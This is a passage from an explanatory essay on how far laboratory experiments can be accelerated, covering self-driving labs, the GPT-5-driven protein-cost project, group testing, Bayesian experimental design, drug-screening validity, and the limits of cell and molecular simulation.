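The 15-year wait also depended on Lenski's choice of conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained bacteria that could eat citrate within 12 to 100 generations by making citrate much more valuable to them. This shows that a path-dependent process can be much faster under different conditions, though it doesn't refute Blount's account of what happened in Lenski's flask.

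Lenski's daily routine also includes idle time, because his bacteria use up their sugar within hours and then wait for the next transfer. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes without a break would reach 80,000 generations in about three years. But they would be adapting to constant plenty rather than to the daily cycle of plenty and hunger in Lenski's experiment.

### Can a cell's metabolism go faster?

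Warmth speeds up most living things. Metabolism as a whole behaves roughly as if it had an activation energy of 0.65 electronvolts, so by Arrhenius's formula it should run about four times as fast at 37 °C as at 20 °C. Kelly's statement on The Technium that the slow metabolism of a cell "cannot be sped up" is therefore too strong, but it is nearly right for human cells, which already live at 37 °C. Warming them to 40 °C would speed them up by about a quarter at best, and a few degrees more would kill them.

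Most reactions in a cell are fast, and many enzymes convert hundreds of molecules a second. Growth is slow because a cell has so much to make. *E. coli* has 4.6 million letters of DNA, which it copies in two directions at once, at about 1,000 letters a second in each direction, so a complete copy takes nearly 40 minutes. It can still divide every 20 minutes because it starts the next copy before finishing the last, so it finishes copies twice as often even though each one takes just as long.

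Anissimov proposes a faster chemical imitation of a cell, but it would behave like the original only if it sped up every reaction by the same factor. Suppose a cell makes and breaks down some protein. If the imitation made the protein ten times as fast but broke it down only five times as fast, the amount of protein would settle at about twice the normal level, and anything that depends on it would malfunction. A cell has thousands of reactions, and nobody has built a version of a whole cell that speeds them all up equally.

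Biologists can test a new gene within hours in cell-free extract, the working contents of cells they have broken open. Putting the gene into living cells and growing them takes days. The extract usually makes protein more slowly than an intact cell would, so the time saved comes from skipping growth rather than from faster metabolism.

Anissimov's better argument is that treating ageing may not require a complete understanding of the cell, because doctors might be able to repair damage faster than it builds up. That could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, including those that must be done in sequence. Anyone testing such a repair would still have to wait to see how soon the damage returned.

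| Process | What can shorten the wait | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Proton decay | Watching more protons | Size of the detector; false signals |
| Wear in a part that is often idle | Running it continuously | Heat or other damage from constant use |
| Chemical ageing of a chip | Raising the temperature | Failures that heat adds, or speeds up too little |
| Diffusion | Shortening the distance (time falls with its square) | How small the apparatus can be |
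| Falling | Reducing the height (time falls with its square root) | Loss of precision; sticking to surfaces |
| Growth of bacteria | Richer food, warmth, a faster species | Death from overheating; differences between species |
| Evolution of bacteria | Stronger selection, less idle time, restarting from frozen samples | New conditions may change what evolves |
| Ageing in mice | Starting with old animals | Misses effects that need treatment from youth |
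| Human development and ageing | Studying people of different ages at once; using shorter-lived animals | A new treatment has no past to study; animals may respond differently |

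## How much faster do robots and parallel experiments make a laboratory?

Laboratories add delays to the time that an experiment's chemistry or biology requires. A culture may be ready at midnight but sit until somebody reads it in the morning, or a chemist may prepare sixteen reactions one by one when they could all run at once. Robots can remove much of this delay, mostly by raising throughput. The latency of each experiment often stays close to the time that the chemistry or biology requires.

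### The loop

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, in a loop. The software contains a model that predicts, for example, how much hydrogen each mixture of chemicals will produce, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software proposes the mixtures that seem most worth testing. Robots weigh out the ingredients, run the reactions and measure the products. The software then updates the model with the measurements and proposes the next batch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the term only for robotic laboratories where software also interprets the results and selects the next experiments.

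Ross King led the work on two early machines of this kind, Adam and Eve. Adam studied the genes of yeast, and King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Eve searched for drugs, and he considers it the forerunner of today's self-driving laboratories. By 2009 Adam could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. It could therefore produce a thousand results a day, but testing a new hypothesis could still take five days.

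Software can update the model and choose the next batch of experiments in seconds or minutes. Preparation and measurement also get faster, because robots work at night and handle many samples together. The reaction or growth in between takes as long as before, unless somebody finds another way to run it.

### A plate with 1,536 wells

High-throughput screening uses robots to test very large numbers of compounds, usually to find starting points for new drugs. The densest plate in common use fits 1,536 wells into the area of a standard 96-well plate, and each well holds a few millionths of a litre. In 2006, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health used 1,536-well plates to test more than 60,000 compounds on an enzyme, each at seven or more concentrations. That is at least 420,000 tests, enough to need 274 plates. A person doing one test every five minutes, eight hours a day, seven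 days a week, would need 12 years.

Testing every concentration at the start also saved a round. The chemist with 96 wells first looked for a promising compound, then varied its concentration. With enough wells, she could do both at once, using seven times as much material. A laboratory can sometimes reduce serial depth this way, by running every experiment it might have chosen after seeing the first result.

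The enzyme screen suited robots because enzymes act quickly. Suppose a biologist instead wants to know which of 1,536 compounds stop human cancer cells from multiplying. The cells divide about once a day, and she needs three days of growth to see a clear difference. The plate yields 1,536 results in three days, an average of one every 2.8 minutes, but she has none until the third day. If a person needs eight hours to set up and read the plate and a robot needs one hour, the robot shortens the round from 80 hours to 73.

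### Eight days with a mobile robot

The chemist Andrew Cooper's team at the University of Liverpool built a robot that drives around an ordinary laboratory and uses its instruments. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020), the robot searched for better photocatalysts (materials that use light to drive a reaction) for making hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying the mixture in ten ways, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

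In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that the robot was about 40 times faster than a person. This is based on an estimate that one experiment takes a person half a day. At that rate, 688 experiments would take 344 days, which is 43 times as long as the robot needed.

The robot moves slowly because Burger and colleagues limited its base, for safety, to 0.3 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace. It saved time by processing 16 samples together and working around the clock. A chemist who also handled 16 at a time and finished one batch each working day would need 43 working days, or about two calendar months, to do the same work. The robot would be only seven or eight times as fast as that chemist. Hebenstreit and colleagues also point out that the measured speedup depends on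 the baseline, and that setup time can cancel the benefit of automation in a small project.

### Taking readings as the liquid flows

Chemists can also get more measurements out of each run. In a flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through a thin tube, where they react and flow past a sensor. Normally the chemist sets a mixture, waits for conditions to settle, takes one reading and changes the settings. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps changing the mixture while sensors take readings as often as every half second. Software calculates which conditions each bit of liquid has passed through. The group used the system to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that can emit light, and collected at least ten times as much data as with the usual method.

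A reaction that takes ten seconds still takes ten seconds in this system, but it can yield 20 readings instead of one. Most of the time saved would otherwise have been spent waiting for the equipment to settle. Ten times as much data probably provides less than ten times as much information, because neighbouring readings come from almost the same mixture. The method also works only for properties that a sensor can measure in a moving liquid, so it can't be used to test the strength of a metal part or the lifespan of a mouse.

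### GPT-5 and the protein recipe

Language models now choose the experiments in some automated laboratories. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston, to make one fluorescent test protein more cheaply in cell-free extract. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project tested more than 36,000 mixtures, with four copies of each, and used only about three litres of liquid. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

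The plates normally incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds could in principle have taken five days instead of six months. Even the last three rounds, which were faster, took two months. Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but they describe a lot of human work between rounds. Staff prepared the reagents, loaded the plates and wrote the robots' protocols. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and the DNA.

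Even the 20 hours was longer than biologically necessary. Depending on which incubator was free, some plates incubated with shaking for only six hours. Others stayed in for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy.

This project shows that a language model can run such a loop, but it doesn't measure how much time the model saved, because nobody ran the same search without it. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and people had improved the extract and the DNA. OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine.

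### Typical and best speed-ups

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected reported speed-ups for physical laboratory work, including these:

| Task | Conventional work | Automated work | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 times |
| Isolating bacterial colonies | Manual selection | 2,000 colonies an hour | More than 20 times |
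| Sintering (fusing a powder with heat) | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36 times |
| Testing photocatalysts | Half a day each | 688 in eight days | About 40 times |

Sintering is the only one of these examples in which the process itself clearly became faster. The colonies still had to grow before the robot could pick them. The protein project's six months included shipping delays, and the researchers think better planning could have cut the total to two months, while continuous operation could have cut it to one or two weeks.

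Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite a projection that self-driving laboratories could speed up the discovery of materials and molecules by 10 to 100 times. In that projection, robots account for a factor of only two, and continuous operation for a factor of two or three. Most of the rest would come from choosing better experiments and getting more out of each run, as flow reactors do.

The broadest benchmark measures only the gain from choosing experiments better. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 33 published comparisons of how many experiments a laboratory needed to reach a given result with and without a better selection method. The median saving was a factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The highest figure came from a simulated search for metal films, which used a model built from earlier measurements. Like most of the comparisons, it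 used random choice as its baseline, and a competent chemist should usually do better than that.

Only seven of the 33 factors came from physical experiments done for the comparison. Their median was 18, which looks better, but two of the seven come from scoring the same search in different ways. Adesiji and colleagues also found that only 40 per cent of 111 papers on self-driving laboratories tried to benchmark performance, and laboratories with disappointing numbers may be less likely to publish them. None of these factors measures calendar time saved, because dropping experiments that would have shared a plate saves no time.

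### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Its software plans recipes using calculations and the published literature, robots carry them out, and the software changes the recipe if the product is wrong. The lab chose its targets from compounds that computers had predicted would be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) reported that it attempted 58 compounds and made 41 novel ones in 17 days of continuous work.

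The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify what it had made. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at particular angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. But similar crystals can produce very similar patterns, and a powder may contain several compounds whose peaks overlap. After the paper appeared, other scientists questioned whether the patterns identified the compounds unambiguously, and whether the materials were new.

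Szymanski and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded in *Author Correction* (2026) that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They changed the end of the paper's title from "synthesis of novel materials" to "synthesis of inorganic materials". They also removed one compound because they had mistakenly included it in the software's training data. They re-analysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while four remained inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

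Making 36 compounds in 17 days is still about two a day, so the claim about speed barely changes. The claim about discovery fails because making a compound that chemists already know is useful practice for a robot but adds no new material. The correction also came more than two years after the 17-day experiment, so people took much longer to settle what some of the powders were than the robots took to make them.

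### What else runs short

A series of machines can go no faster than its slowest one. Suppose a robot prepares 16 samples in an hour, but the instrument that analyses them needs 15 minutes for each. Analysing all 16 takes four hours, so a second robot would only lengthen the queue. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect a similar bottleneck in science as a whole. They argue that if AI makes hypotheses nearly free and nobody invests in ways to test them, AI will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

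Cooper told Chemistry World that adding a missing instrument to a hard-wired automated system can take a year, which is why his team at Liverpool made its robot mobile. The robot could drive to within 10 millimetres of its target, but placing a vial required an accuracy better than half a millimetre. Burger and colleagues had the robot touch a fixed cube at six points whenever it arrived at a station, which reduced the error to about a tenth of a millimetre.

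Small error rates matter more when a laboratory runs unattended. Over about two months in 2019, the Liverpool system's errors fell from 1.5 per cent of samples to less than 0.5 per cent. At 86 samples a day, errors went from more than one a day to less than one every two days. If each error had stopped work until someone arrived, the higher rate would have wasted many nights. Most of the errors came from equipment other than the robot, and people still had to restock the vials.

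Handling liquids also causes problems. In the first round of the GPT-5 project, supposedly identical wells sometimes differed by more than 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some that the machines dispensed badly and changed others that formed solids. The typical variation fell to 17 per cent. The number of repeats needed grows with the square of the noise, so their changes were equivalent to a roughly fivefold increase in throughput.

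Materials can run out or become too expensive. OpenAI says the cost of reagents becomes the limit when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions, and most of the enzymes GPT-5 proposed weren't for sale. Samples from patients are even harder to get in large numbers. One biomedical researcher told Hebenstreit and colleagues that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

### The Human Genome Project

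A laboratory's speed at the start of a project can be a poor guide to its speed at the end. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early. Its laboratories began pilot work on large-scale human sequencing in 1996, passed their first billion letters in November 1999, and passed their second billion about four months later.

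Better machines were one reason. Technicians had poured slabs of gel by hand and loaded them with DNA samples. From 1998 they could buy machines that sorted the DNA in 96 thin tubes, refilled the tubes automatically and ran for hours with little attention. Money and rivalry also helped. After Celera, a private company, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome first, the public project sped up its schedule and bought many more machines.

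Sequencing could speed up this much because few of its steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Laboratories in several countries could read different fragments at the same time, and computers could join the fragments by matching their overlapping ends. Methods kept improving after the project ended, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

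The "finished" human genome of 2003 still lacked about 8 per cent of the DNA. Much of the missing part consisted of long repeated stretches, and the machines read only several hundred letters at a time, so fragments from different places looked the same. More of those machines wouldn't have solved this. Researchers published the first complete sequence in 2022, after engineers developed machines that could read many thousands of letters at a time.

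## How much time does a better choice of experiments save?

Robots let a laboratory run more experiments, but choosing experiments well may reduce the number it needs. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov guesses that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. Simple mathematics shows when such a large saving is possible and when it also saves time.

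### What ten experiments can reveal

Information theory measures in bits how much an experimenter learns. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. An experiment with *m* distinguishable results yields at most log₂ *m* bits, so a yes-or-no experiment yields at most one.

Ten yes-or-no experiments can produce only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of results. If a scientist has 1,025 hypotheses, at least two of them must predict the same sequence, and she can't tell those two apart, even if she chooses each experiment based on the results so far. With too few experiments she can still guess, but *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that her chance of success falls exponentially with the number of experiments she is short. If 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely, nine experiments give her at most a one-in-two chance of finding the right one, and five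 give her at most one in 32.

Anissimov's ratio is possible within this limit. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes a method that Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for screening American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood samples from many men and tests the mixture, instead of testing each sample separately. A negative result clears all of the men at once.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 recruits has syphilis. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests, but pooling their samples reduces this to ten. The laboratory gives each recruit a different ten-digit binary label, as in the search for causal structure. For each digit position, it tests a pool of samples from all the recruits with a 1 in that position. A positive result means the infected man's label has a 1 there, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the ten results identify him. Testing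 a pool of half the recruits gives about one bit of information, while testing a single recruit gives only 0.011 bits on average because the result is almost certain to be negative.

The saving depends on the problem as well as on who designs the tests. If ten of the 1,000 men have syphilis, no method can always find them with fewer than 78 tests. If 500 have it, the laboratory might need 999 tests whether it pools the blood or tests the men one by one. Aldridge and colleagues also warn that mixing in too much healthy blood could dilute the signs of infection until the test misses them.

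Ten experiments can reveal far more if each has more than two possible results. An instrument that distinguishes 1,000 levels provides almost ten bits per reading, so ten readings could in principle separate 10³⁰ hypotheses. Errors reduce the information each experiment provides. A yes-or-no test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so it would take at least 19 such tests to reliably distinguish as many hypotheses as ten error-free ones.

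### When one candidate in a thousand works

In trial and error, the experimenter only wants a candidate that works. If a fraction *r* of the candidates work, choosing at random takes about 1/*r* tests on average, while choosing perfectly takes one. With one good candidate in 1,000, perfect choice cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 1,000, which is larger than Anissimov's ratio. This is consistent with the limit on information, because picking out one candidate in 1,000 takes about ten bits, which the perfect chooser must already have from theory or earlier data.

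The one remaining test still takes as long as before. If each candidate needs three days in a cell culture, a thousand tests in a row would take about eight years, and perfect choice would save nearly all of that. But if the biologist fills a 1,536-well plate with randomly chosen candidates, she has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one that works, and she also has her answer in three days. If only one candidate in a million works, random choice takes about 650 plates on average, or more than five years at one plate every three days. Better choice therefore saves the most time when there are far more candidates than the laboratory can test at once.

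An experimenter who tests candidates one at a time can stop when she succeeds, but this saves at most half the tests on average if a failed test gives no information about the other candidates. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) study this kind of search in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*. Finding one item among *n* in *k* rounds takes about *n*(*k* + 1)/(2*k*) tests on average. For 1,000 candidates, that is 1,000 tests in one batch, 750 in two rounds and about 500 one at a time, which takes hundreds of times as long as running the whole batch at once.

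### Fewer tests or fewer rounds

Working in sequence helps much more when each result shows where to look next. Suppose the chemist wants to find the lowest concentration of her compound that stops bacteria from growing, and the threshold could be at any of 1,024 positions on a scale. Testing the middle of the scale rules out half the positions. She keeps testing the middle of what is left and finds the threshold after ten tests.

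If she has to run all her tests at once, she needs 1,023, one for each boundary between neighbouring positions. In two rounds she needs only 62. The first 31 divide the scale into 32 stretches of 32 positions, and another 31 find the right position within one stretch. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed in *k* rounds grows in proportion to *kn*^(1/*k*), and that no other strategy can do much better.

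The best number of rounds depends on how long a test takes and what it costs. These invented examples assume that the laboratory can run all the tests in a round side by side:

| Rounds | Tests in all | Slow, cheap test (30 days, $1) | Quick, dear test (1 minute, $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 30 days, $1,023 | 1 minute, $1,023,000 |
| 2 | 62 | 60 days, $62 | 2 minutes, $62,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 days, $15 | 5 minutes, $15,000 |
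| 10 | 10 | 300 days, $10 | 10 minutes, $10,000 |

With the slow, cheap test, the single batch is clearly worth it, because it saves nine months for about $1,000. The batch saves only nine minutes with the quick, expensive test, for about $1 million. If the quick test also needs an instrument that takes one sample at a time, the ten-step search is the fastest as well as the cheapest, because it takes ten minutes and the batch takes 17 hours.

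Larger batches soon stop helping much. A batch of *B* tests divides the number of remaining positions by *B* + 1, so a 96-well plate cuts the search from ten rounds to two. Removing the second round would take more than ten times as many wells.

Finding the infected recruit and finding the threshold both require about ten bits of information. With only ten tests, the first search takes one round and the second takes ten, because a pool can contain any combination of recruits, while a test at one concentration shows only whether the threshold is higher or lower. A more flexible test could therefore reduce the number of rounds without speeding up any single experiment.

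A few rounds of experiments can sometimes avoid both a huge batch and a long chain. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) cites a proof that if a laboratory must fix all its pools in advance and still be certain of finding every infected person, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number infected. If later pools can depend on earlier results, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number infected. *Optimal group testing* (2019) shows that in large populations, just two rounds can get close to the smallest possible number of tests if a small chance of error is acceptable.

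### Choosing the most informative experiment

Most experiments don't divide the hypotheses as neatly as a blood test does. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general way to compare experiments by how much information they can be expected to provide, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the methods that grew out of his idea. Uncertainty about a set of hypotheses with probabilities *p* is

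*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the expected information gain of an experiment is

*H* before the experiment − average *H* after it

where the average covers every possible result, weighted by its probability. An algorithm calculates this for each experiment the laboratory could run, picks the highest, waits for the result, updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem and starts again. This is adaptive design, in which earlier results guide each new choice.

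The chemist can use expected gain to choose how to test her colleague's suggestion that the compound only makes the liquid look clearer. If she considers both explanations equally likely, her uncertainty is one bit. Measuring the cloudiness again has an expected gain of zero, because both explanations predict the same reading. A count of living cells that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would leave her 90 per cent sure of one explanation or the other. That would reduce her uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the count has an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

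The most informative experiment isn't always the fastest way to learn. Suppose the count takes three days, and a rougher test takes one day but is wrong 20 per cent of the time. One rough test yields 0.28 bits, but three in a row yield 0.59 bits if their errors are independent, which is slightly more than the count yields in the same three days.

Rainforth and colleagues say that adaptive design is usually more effective than fixing every experiment at the start. When a laboratory runs experiments in a batch, the algorithm should choose them together, as *CO-BED* (2023) describes. If it instead picks the 96 experiments with the highest individual scores, they might be nearly identical.

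These calculations can take a lot of computing. With the simplest general method, halving the typical error in the estimated gain takes about eight times as much. Faster computers and better algorithms help, and so would a faster mind. A harder problem arises when nobody has thought of the true explanation, because the algorithm will then efficiently choose experiments that distinguish between wrong ones. Rainforth and colleagues accept that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

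### Searching for the best recipe

Laboratories often care more about finding the best recipe than the right explanation. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes Bayesian optimisation as the most widely used method of choosing the next experiment in self-driving laboratories. Its model usually assumes that similar recipes give similar results. In each round, the software scores the untried recipes using the model's predictions and their uncertainty, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score.

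One common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent. The model predicts 72 for one recipe, with a typical error of 1, and 65 for another, with a typical error of 15. The expected improvements are about 2.0 and 3.8, so the software tries the second recipe, even though it will probably yield less than the first, because it could yield much more.

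Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest between this method and 50 expert chemists to improve the yield of one reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists' early lead suggests that knowing chemistry saves several experiments, so a thinker who combined that knowledge with the algorithm's way of choosing experiments should beat either. In a simpler contest to find the best temperature for making a material, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten.

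These gains over experts are much smaller than Anissimov's hundredfold ratio. One of the cases that Adesiji and colleagues collected does reach that ratio, but it compares an algorithm with random choice rather than with a lesser intelligence. In that simulated search for metal films, the algorithm matched in 100 steps what random choice achieved in 10,000.

The advantage over random choice also changes during a search, typically peaking after 10 to 20 experiments for each setting the laboratory can vary. It then shrinks, because the order of the experiments matters less once they cover most of the possibilities. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments needed rose in proportion to how sharply the results peaked around the best recipe. If only one recipe works and testing similar recipes gives no hint of it, the search becomes trial and error.

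*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation* also extends the method to measurements taken partway through an experiment. If an early reading predicts a poor result, the laboratory can stop the experiment and use the time for something else. This can save calendar time even when it doesn't reduce the number of experiments started, but only if the early reading predicts the final one well.

### A better test or more tests?

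Drug companies rely heavily on early readings because they can't try thousands of compounds in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between how it ranks candidates and how the outcome that matters would rank them, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 often improves decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested.

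As a simplified example, suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients, and a company tests 10,000 candidates and picks the top scorer. If the correlation between test scores and results in patients is 0.5, the top scorer has about a 32 per cent chance of working. Testing 100,000 candidates raises this to 44 per cent, but testing 10,000 with a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 49 per cent. To get a candidate's expected result in patients, in standard deviations above average, multiply its test score, measured the same way, by the correlation. If the correlation is zero, the top scorer among a million is therefore no more likely to work than a candidate picked at random. Testing more candidates helps less because it raises the top score only slightly, from typically 3.85 standard deviations above average among 10,000 candidates to 4.38 among 100,000.

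Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good enough and each test passes a tenth of all candidates. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70.

The model assumes that test scores and real outcomes follow bell curves, and that the correlation is as strong among the highest scorers as among the rest. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The second assumption may make large screens look more effective than they are, because some of the highest scores come from compounds that interfere with the test, as the chemist's compound might by clearing the liquid. Testing more compounds finds more such compounds.

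Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though new methods over part of that time let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive tests led to good treatments and so were no longer needed, leaving researchers with diseases for which the tests are poor. They admit this hypothesis is hard to check, because predictive validity can't be measured precisely without giving a large number of compounds to both animals and patients, which nobody can do.

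Later evidence mostly fits the model but doesn't test it directly. The 2023 review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in people, and that in some fields, such as stroke, there is no evidence that animal results carry over to patients. These findings support the claim that many tests predict badly, but they don't show how much a better test would help.

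After reviewing its failures, AstraZeneca ran fewer projects and demanded better evidence for each. The share of its drug candidates that got through the third phase of trials rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016, although the company changed several things at once. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose mechanism had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Companies can look up much of that genetic evidence in existing databases, so using it to choose drugs takes little calendar time. A new laboratory test takes longer to establish, because researchers can't know how well it predicts the outcome in patients until they have seen how the drugs affect some patients.

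## Can simulation replace experiment, and how is a simulation checked?

Researchers can use a computer simulation in place of a slow or expensive experiment, much as drug companies use quick tests to predict what would happen in patients. On The Technium, Kelly assumes that simulations can run faster than nature but says that testing them has "to match the rate of their targets". He overestimates both the speed of simulations and the time it takes to test them.

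### How fast do simulations run?

The most detailed simulations of molecules calculate the force on every atom, move each atom a tiny distance, and then repeat. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take milliseconds to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. These steps must run one after another because each starts from the positions where the last one ended, so extra processors help only if they make each step faster.

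The American company D. E. Shaw Research builds supercomputers called Anton just for this. The first one took 100 days to simulate tens of thousands of atoms for one millisecond, according to C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012). *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the third version simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the real molecules are still about 860 million times faster than the machine, and simulating one second would take 27 years.

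At that rate, simulating one 105-minute cell cycle would take about 170,000 years for a cell of a million atoms, and even the smallest bacteria have billions. Simulations at this level of detail therefore cover only "short periods of a cell cycle", according to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*.

To simulate a whole cell cycle, biologists have to simplify. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated a bacterium that other researchers had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. They tracked molecules as they moved and reacted, but not individual atoms. Simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*), 82 times as long as the cell takes. The team ran 50 simulations, each using two graphics processors for four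 to six days (Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). With enough processors, all 50 could finish within six days, but a drop of culture can hold millions of real cells, each dividing in less than two hours.

The simulation is useful because no microscope can follow every kind of molecule in a living cell at once. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, says it can give "the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously". The average length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real length. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had repeatedly compared the model with experiments and refined it. Correctly predicting how the cell would behave after an untested genetic change would be stronger evidence.

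An earlier model of another small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, split the cell into 28 modules and solved each one separately in steps of one second. Simulating one division took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. Simulations of the solar system run far faster than nature because they can treat each planet as little more than a moving point with a mass. A simulation can run faster than the process it models only when most of the details don't affect the result, and someone has to work out which details can be left out.

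### Testing a model on the past

Researchers can check a model without waiting for new events if they have records of past events that were not used to build it. This test is called a hindcast. Weather forecasters are well placed to run hindcasts because they have detailed global records going back decades.

Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from weather records from 1979 to 2017. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to calculate the next six hours, and after 40 steps it has a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

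When DeepMind's researchers tested GraphCast on the weather of 2018, it was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. One chip, taking a minute per forecast, could produce two forecasts for every day of that year in about 12 hours. The test was this quick only because people had spent decades collecting the records. The European forecasting centre that runs the conventional model began issuing regular forecasts from its own learned model in February 2025.

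Hindcasts can mislead because modellers can see the answers. Suppose a team tries 20 useless versions of a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing well on the test year by luck. The chance that at least one does well is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the team publishes only that version, its success is very weak evidence that the model works. An honest team can make the same mistake by adjusting its model each time it sees the score.

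### AlphaFold's blind test

In a blind test, modellers predict results that others have obtained but not published. Protein scientists adopted this method because earlier claims of success had misled them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and by the early 1990s several groups claimed rapid progress in predicting the shape from the sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the structures. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP, a contest held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they haven't released, teams submit predictions, and assessors score them without knowing which team made which.

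AlphaFold could learn from the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which can take a laboratory months to years to work out (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Training the program took about 11 days. In the 2020 contest, CASP14, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. Jumper and colleagues also ran a hindcast on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had released after AlphaFold's training data ended and that did not closely resemble proteins in the training set. The typical error was 1.46 ångströms.

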